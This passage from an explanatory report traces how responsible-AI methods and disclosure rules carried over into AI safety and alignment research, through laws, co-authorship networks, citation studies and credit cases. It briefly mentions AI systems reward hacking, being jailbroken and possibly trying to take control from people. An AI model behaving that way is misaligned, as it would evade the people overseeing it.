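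The California law has been in force since January 2026. A developer that releases a new frontier model must publish its intended uses, the restrictions on its use and the languages it supports, disclosures that resemble those in the 2018 model card. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may put all of this in a system card or model card. Another California law, in force since the same month, requires developers of generative AI to post a general summary of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains personal information.

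The EU's AI Act has a similar rule. Since August 2025, companies that release a new general-purpose model have had to publish a summary of its training content on an official template. They have until August 2027 to do the same for older models. They must also give regulators more detailed technical documentation on request. Companies that have signed the safety part of the code also send the EU's AI Office a full report on severe risks, but the public may see only a summary.

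New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. None of these laws requires developers to publish a general-purpose model's error rates by race, gender or age, the results Mitchell and colleagues most wanted. The rules on training data cover some of the datasheet's questions, but they require only a general summary, which is much less detailed than the answers Gebru and colleagues had in mind.

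## What co-authorship and citations show about the transfer, 2020 to 2026

System cards list the tests a lab ran on a model but seldom trace them to earlier research. Publication records can help trace them because they show who wrote papers together and whose work they cited. Researchers have used these records mainly to study how separate AI safety and AI ethics have become. This is related to, but different from, the question of which techniques carried over.

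### Co-authors in safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller measured how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They began with 102,329 papers that appeared at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then worked as follows:

1. They kept papers that matched at least one term from a list of safety terms or a list of ethics terms.
2. A language model read the titles and abstracts and removed papers that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.
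3. They gave each paper a score, the number of matching safety terms divided by the number of all matching terms. A score of 1 means pure safety, 0 means pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed.
4. They combined the scores of each person's papers and labelled the person in the same way.
5. They drew a network with a link between any two people who had written a paper together, leaving out everyone with only one paper. This left 4,564 people.

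A paper that matches "reward hacking", "interpretability" and "gender bias", for example, scores 2/3 and is mixed.

Of all the links, 83.1% connect researchers in the same group, either safety or ethics. If people paired up at random, the figure would be about half, so the divide looks large. Of the links that involve a safety researcher, 73.5% are with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics is 68.2%.

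If the calculation has only two groups, these three percentages are exactly consistent. For every 100 links between the groups, there would be 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of the 591 links, or 83.1%, would be within a group. But 51% of the people in the network are mixed, and Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they treated them. They may have left out the mixed authors' links, in which case the headline figure describes fewer than half of the people, or they may have assigned each mixed author to the closer group.

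The second possibility seems more likely. If the labels are read strictly, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot have written a paper together, because it would have to match only safety terms and also only ethics terms. The links between the groups therefore probably come from people who have done some work in both.

Some of the similarity between co-authors is also automatic, because the terms in a shared paper count towards the label of everyone who wrote it. If five people write two robustness papers together and nothing else, all ten links among them count as links between safety researchers, whatever they think of ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random over the same network. Shuffling removes the automatic similarity along with any real preference, so the check can't show how much of the result comes from each. A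 fairer test would label each pair of co-authors using only papers they did not write together. It would probably still show a divide, but a smaller one.

### Where the responsible AI tools fall

The keyword lists matter more for the question of transfer than any of these percentages. They split the four families of responsible AI tools between the two groups:

| Family | Examples from the safety list | Examples from the ethics list |
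|---|---|---|
| Explanation | "interpretability", "explainability", "black-box models" | "transparency" |
| Robustness | "AI robustness", "distributional shift", "prompt injection" | None |
| Fairness | None | "fairness metrics", "gender bias", "debiasing" |
| Privacy | None | "data privacy", "algorithmic privacy" |

The line between safety and ethics therefore divides what people called responsible AI in 2018. Someone who studied saliency maps in 2020 and circuits in 2024 would probably count as a safety researcher throughout. So would Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who went from breaking image defences to breaking jailbreak defences. The study mostly cannot detect a transfer in explanation and robustness, because it groups the old work with the new. It is more informative about fairness and privacy, where a divide between researchers is consistent with the limited use of group metrics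 and differential privacy in alignment work.

The lists also contain very general words. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", so a fairness paper whose abstract mentions validation can be labelled mixed. On 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled by hand, the false-positive rate was 41.3% for the safety list and 56% for the ethics list. The language model then removed most of the irrelevant papers, but the remaining papers were still labelled by the terms they contained. The large share of mixed authors is therefore weak evidence that half of these researchers work in both fields.

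The preprint lists about 81 of the 114 safety terms and 82 of the 102 ethics terms. Checking the rest requires the code and data, which Roytburg and Miller released with the conference version in 2026.

### A few people on most of the paths

Two researchers who have never written a paper together may still be linked by a shared co-author or a longer chain of co-authors. Roytburg and Miller found that 58.0% of the shortest chains between safety and ethics researchers pass through the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people. They conclude that contact between the fields depends on a small number of people.

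With shuffled labels, however, the figure is 52.9%. Those 46 people would lie on most of the shortest paths between any two groups of this size, so only about five percentage points are specific to safety and ethics. Removing the 100 best-connected authors reduces the share to zero, but it also does so with shuffled labels.

The distances between people show a mild separation:

| Pairs of researchers | Connected within five steps | Connected within seven steps |
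|---|---|---|
| Two in safety | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| One in each field | 16.9% | 33.8% |
| Two in ethics | 15.0% | 29.5% |

If the field labels were shuffled at random, 21.5% of cross-field pairs would be connected within five steps. The actual share is lower, so some barrier exists. Still, a randomly chosen ethics researcher is slightly closer to a random safety researcher than to another ethics researcher, presumably because ethics researchers are more scattered. At seven steps, the share of cross-field pairs connected differs from the average for within-field pairs by one percentage point, which is not statistically significant.

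Roytburg and Miller also built a network that links two papers if they share an author. Only 46.5% of the links involving a safety paper connect it to another safety paper. Many people evidently write papers of both kinds, even if they rarely cover both subjects in the same paper.

### Other ways to draw the boundary

A group of social science PhD students studied co-authorship within safety research alone. For *What holds AI safety together*, a post on the forum LessWrong, they chose 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 by hand, with 1,815 authors. They also corrected for team size, because a paper with 50 authors creates 1,225 links and a paper with five creates only ten. On a paper with n authors, each link gets the weight

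$$w = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

The 50-author paper then counts for 175 and the five-author paper for 5, so the larger team has 35 times the weight instead of 122 times. Roytburg and Miller describe no such correction, and a few very large teams could noticeably affect their figures.

More than 95% of the authors belonged to one connected network. Fewer than 10% had more than one affiliation across their papers, but they made up over 60% of the quarter of authors who most often lay on the paths between others. Many of them had moved between universities and companies in mid-career. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers but collaborated less widely than the leading universities. This suggests that methods may reach the labs through new staff as well as joint papers.

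Commenters objected that 200 papers is a small sample and that the selection reflects one community's view of its canon. One thought universities might look more central than they are because fellowship programmes borrow mentors from them. The sample also contains too little ethics research to show what safety researchers took from that field.

Some definitions of safety are much wider. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) mapped the terms in peer-reviewed papers and found four clusters, the largest of which was about people and society and included terms such as trust and accountability. By that definition, much of responsible AI was always part of safety. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find that "alignment" can likewise mean that a system does its task reliably, that it does not worsen social problems, or that it will not try to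 take control from people. In the social sense, a test for gender bias is already alignment work and does not need to be transferred.

The mix of topics has also changed. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), work on understanding models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while the combined share of robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling grew from 18% to 60%. Fairness stayed near 40% of ethics papers and privacy near 22%. The 2020 safety percentages may come from a small sample, since they would fit a total of just 34 papers, 19 of them on understanding models. The falling share also doesn't mean that interest in interpretability declined, because the whole field grew quickly.

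*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) counts how often particular methods appear in safety research. Adversarial training appears 131 times, concept-based methods and steering 69, circuit analysis 66 and sparse autoencoders 26, so adversarial training is both the oldest of the four and the most common. The count does not separate alignment research from ordinary work on robust classifiers, so it is better evidence that adversarial training remained in use than that alignment researchers adopted it.

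### Two communities studying the same models

Interpretability is the best-documented case of separate communities. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two groups that both studied language models. They sort researchers by background and professional circle because the groups' methods overlap too much to tell them apart.

The older community came from language research and was publishing analyses of neural networks by 2016. It held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018 and got its own track at ACL, a leading conference on language technology, in 2020. The newer community formed around Chris Olah's circuits articles and began studying language models in 2021. Many of its members came from outside language research, or even outside machine learning. They often joined because they thought advanced AI might threaten human survival and hoped that understanding the models would reduce the risk.

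The two groups also published in different places. Until the middle of 2023, the newer group shared most of its results on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some members argued against publishing at all, saying it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many researchers in the older group did not know this work existed. Many people who joined the newer group did not know the older group's work, because popular guides often started their reading lists in 2021 or 2022.

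Activation patching is the clearest example of lost credit. Vig and colleagues had used it in their 2020 study of gender bias, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues had used it in separate work. In his popular 2022 guide to the field, Neel Nanda credited the technique to a paper from that year by Kevin Meng and others on how models recall facts, though his post on attribution patching does name the gender-bias study. In the guide, he also classed activation patching as mechanistic interpretability, but not the Meng paper that used it.

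Saphra and Wiegreffe also point out that language researchers were studying sparse encodings by 2018, several years before sparse autoencoders became popular in alignment work. Those researchers had already argued over whether correlations were enough or an explanation needed causal experiments.

Much of the evidence for reinvention consists of social media posts by members of the older community, who naturally want credit for their work. Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published in that community before 2021. However, the dates of the activation patching papers are not in doubt. The newcomers also added to the earlier research, which had described what individual attention heads do, by showing how pairs of heads work together to continue a repeated pattern.

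The older community only partly overlaps with responsible AI. Many of its members wanted to know what networks learn about grammar and had no particular interest in fairness or accountability. A method that alignment researchers took from them or reinvented may therefore not have begun as a responsible AI tool.

The groups have since grown closer, partly because students and funders were keen on mechanistic interpretability and older researchers adopted the name. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research. Its academic co-authors include Martin Wattenberg, who had worked on TCAV, and Mor Geva, who studies language models at Tel Aviv University. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes scattered communities converging under the term and counts a 1986 paper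 by Geoffrey Hinton as part of the field's history. Including Hinton's paper is a judgement made in hindsight and does not show that anyone at OpenAI was building on it in 2020.

### How often a citation means influence

Methods usually spread when people read about them and use them, which co-authorship doesn't measure. Citations come closer to measuring it. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) used citations to study whether interpretability research affects the rest of language research. They collected every paper from two large language conferences between 2018 and 2023, plus the papers these cited and the papers that cited them, 185,384 in total.

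Interpretability did well on citation counts. A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper, and most citations to interpretability papers came from other areas. But researchers cited the best-known interpretability papers more often as background than for their methods. Of the 50 most-cited papers from other areas, 28 were not strongly influenced by any interpretability paper, according to labels from the search engine Semantic Scholar.

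Interpretability research did strongly influence some work in other areas. Mosbach and colleagues examined 456 papers from other areas that drew heavily on one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers, and more than a third proposed a new method. They also surveyed 138 researchers and practitioners, most of whom thought that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability research, but not impossible. Among those who did not work on interpretability, 60% said it gave them research ideas, which may never show up in citations.

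The study covers language research, so it gives no figure for alignment. It also leaves out forum posts and articles on labs' own websites, where much of the circuit research appeared. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and their survey only partly fills it. A similar study of alignment would have to include these sources, or it would miss many of the cases where alignment work drew on earlier research.

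### Ten cases of credit

None of these studies traces the references in alignment papers back to responsible AI. Ten works from the labs and from alignment or interpretability research give a rough idea of what such a study might find. They are not a random sample, because each work was already known to resemble an older method. The comparison covers only how they credit that method, not their other references.

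| Later work | Older work | What its authors credit to the older work |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, a way to find circuits | Integrated gradients | The averaging formula |
| RelP, a version of attribution patching | Layer-wise relevance propagation | The rules for passing credit back |
| Heap and colleagues' test of sparse autoencoders | Random-weights test of saliency maps | The test |
| Concept Influence | TCAV | The concept vector |
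| Karvonen and Marks's hiring study | Gender debiasing | An early version of nearly the same procedure |
| The WMDP paper on hazardous knowledge | Machine unlearning | The original idea, but not the procedure |
| GPT-4 system card | Model cards | Inspiration, in a footnote |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Advice on testing image defences | A general point about attackers |
| Nanda's attribution patching | Gradient times input | Nothing; he credits a suggestion by Chris Olah |
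| Anthropic's self-preference test | Surname swap | Nothing |

In the first five cases, comparing the two procedures shows what the later researchers took from the earlier work. EAP-IG is the most straightforward case, because the citation comes with a formula that averages a gradient along a path, as the earlier method does. Reused material is also good evidence, because it is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Hanna and colleagues, for example, generated one of their test sets with code from the gender-bias study.

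The next three citations do acknowledge earlier work, but they are weaker evidence that techniques carried over. The WMDP researchers knew the earlier work on unlearning and wanted something similar, yet their method would look much the same without Cao and Yang's work on a spam filter. A citation may also be there mainly because reviewers expect a paper to mention well-known work on its subject.

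A citation made in good faith can still be wrong about the cited work, and a citation graph would count it like any other. Jha and colleagues cite Roytburg and Miller for high "citation homophily", meaning that researchers mostly cite their own group. But Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship and deliberately avoided citations, which they considered too noisy. The error does little harm to Jha and colleagues' main argument, that "alignment" covers technical goals that can conflict, because they cite the study chiefly to support one of their recommendations, that conferences give different kinds of alignment research separate reviewers.

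A missing citation is the hardest evidence to interpret. Nanda's formula multiplies a difference by a gradient, the usual way to approximate a change in any smooth function, so Olah could have thought of it without any paper on saliency maps. But he knew the saliency literature well, and it may have influenced him without anyone recording it. The same doubt applies to the self-preference test, and only an account from its designers could settle it.
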